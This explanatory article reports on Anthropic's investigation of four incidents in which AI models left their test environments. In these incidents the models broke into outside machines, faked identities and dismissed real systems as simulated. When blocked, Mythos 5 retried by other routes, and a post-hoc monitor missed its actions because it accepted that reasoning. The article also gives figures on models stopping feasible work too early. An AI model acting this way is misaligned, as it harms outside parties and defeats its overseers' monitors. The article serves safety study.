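Anthropic isolated its test environments, added monitors and new tests, and changed its training, but it did not reserve any of these remedies for a particular kind of behavior. This is reasonable for isolation, which works whatever the model's reason for leaving the test. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. But isolation would not have helped in the AISI test, where the internet access was deliberate.

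In the incident involving the early version of Opus 4.6, the command for giving up on a task also needed repair. The model accidentally cut itself off from its target, recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but the command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session. It eventually broke into an outside machine without ever questioning whether it was allowed to. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and is less concerned about it, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

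A working way to quit might also have prevented the internal model's attack. When researchers told that model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun that started when its target disappeared. It gave up in only 40 per cent of those that started later, while it was deliberating about whether the internet was real. So developers should make clear from the beginning that a model can quit an impossible task.

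The value of monitoring varied more between models. Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main records and found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behavior. It also tested the automatic check that Claude Code, its programming tool, runs on an agent's actions before they take effect. That check would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal model's, possibly because that model's work looked like an ordinary exercise.

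When blocked in a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route. A block was therefore generally enough to correct Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 needed a barrier that would hold against repeated attempts.

Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. But the same monitor caught the internal model's attack only because that model had written about the harm. Developers may therefore need to run this kind of monitor both with and without the reasoning.

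The change in training is the nearest counterpart to coaching. Anthropic takes an ordinary training task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. This addresses a pressure present in several of the incidents, in which Opus 4.7, the early Opus 4.6 and the internal model all turned to outside systems after failing to get the flag from the practice target.

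Training models to stop may make them stop too soon. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, a later model. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, it stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4 per cent for the earlier Fable 5.1. Nobody has shown that training on impossible tasks caused this, and changes to the instructions and surrounding software reduced the early stopping. Even so, developers that reward models for stopping should also measure how often they stop when they could have continued.

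### Whether the successors behave better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. In one scenario, a hacking exercise can be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Such actions included faking an identity and breaking into an outsider's system.

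Another set of scenarios gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their test environment. The older Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The problem therefore extended beyond hacking exercises and beyond Mythos 5.

In the hacking scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A nurse who handles a mannequin roughly in a training drill, knowing what it is, may be no danger to patients. So some of the remaining 30 per cent or so may be harmless. But Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when they were real, and the newer models might make the same mistake.

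The rates are also hard to apply to real use, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out misbehavior and nobody knows how often users set impossible tasks with unclear limits. In reruns of the real incident records, where the evidence was genuine, the newer models generally did better than the ones involved. The exception was Opus 5, which, at one point in the internal model's record, held back less often than that model had.

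Still, the newer models' lower rates of biased reasoning are better evidence of correction than they would be if Anthropic had been training for them. Anthropic says it had not closely tracked biased reasoning during training until it analyzed the incidents, so the lower rates came from other changes.

### The missing root cause

Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Mild forms fell from 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training to 2.0 per cent late in training. They should have become more common if reinforcement learning had been rewarding biased reasoning.

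Mythos 5 had a narrower habit that looks more suspicious. In some computer tasks, it justified risky or dishonest acts by saying the website was only simulated. It did so more often than most other recent models, though this too became less common during training. Some of the tasks were faulty and had no solution. The websites really were mock-ups, so the excuse was true in training, and Anthropic suggests its models may have become inclined to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.

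Biased reasoning alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse. On a new test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than most older models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2.

Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 probably contributed. The company trained one on early forms of the tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. It trained the other without them and also penalized it for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

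A later experiment supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a wider range of boundary tasks. The resulting version had an average score for biased reasoning of about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. But the midway copy had scored about 5.2, so the bias was there before the two versions diverged. The missing tasks therefore help explain why training did not remove more of the bias, but not where it came from.

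The choice between the two versions resembles what just culture calls at-risk behavior, in this case by an organization that preferred the more usable model without recognizing the danger. The just-culture response would be to change the incentives behind such choices. Anthropic says it will not accept this sort of compromise in more powerful models.

An outside investigation could test Anthropic's account. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* describes an agreement that gives METR access to records beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, and to ask whether an agent would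 have done something worse in other circumstances.

The initial term was eight weeks, which the parties could extend. If work began when Anthropic announced the agreement, that term would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on November 5, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that it covered the company's use of AI in its research and was separate from the investigation of the incidents. For now, the revised diagnosis of the four incidents rests mainly on Anthropic's own work.
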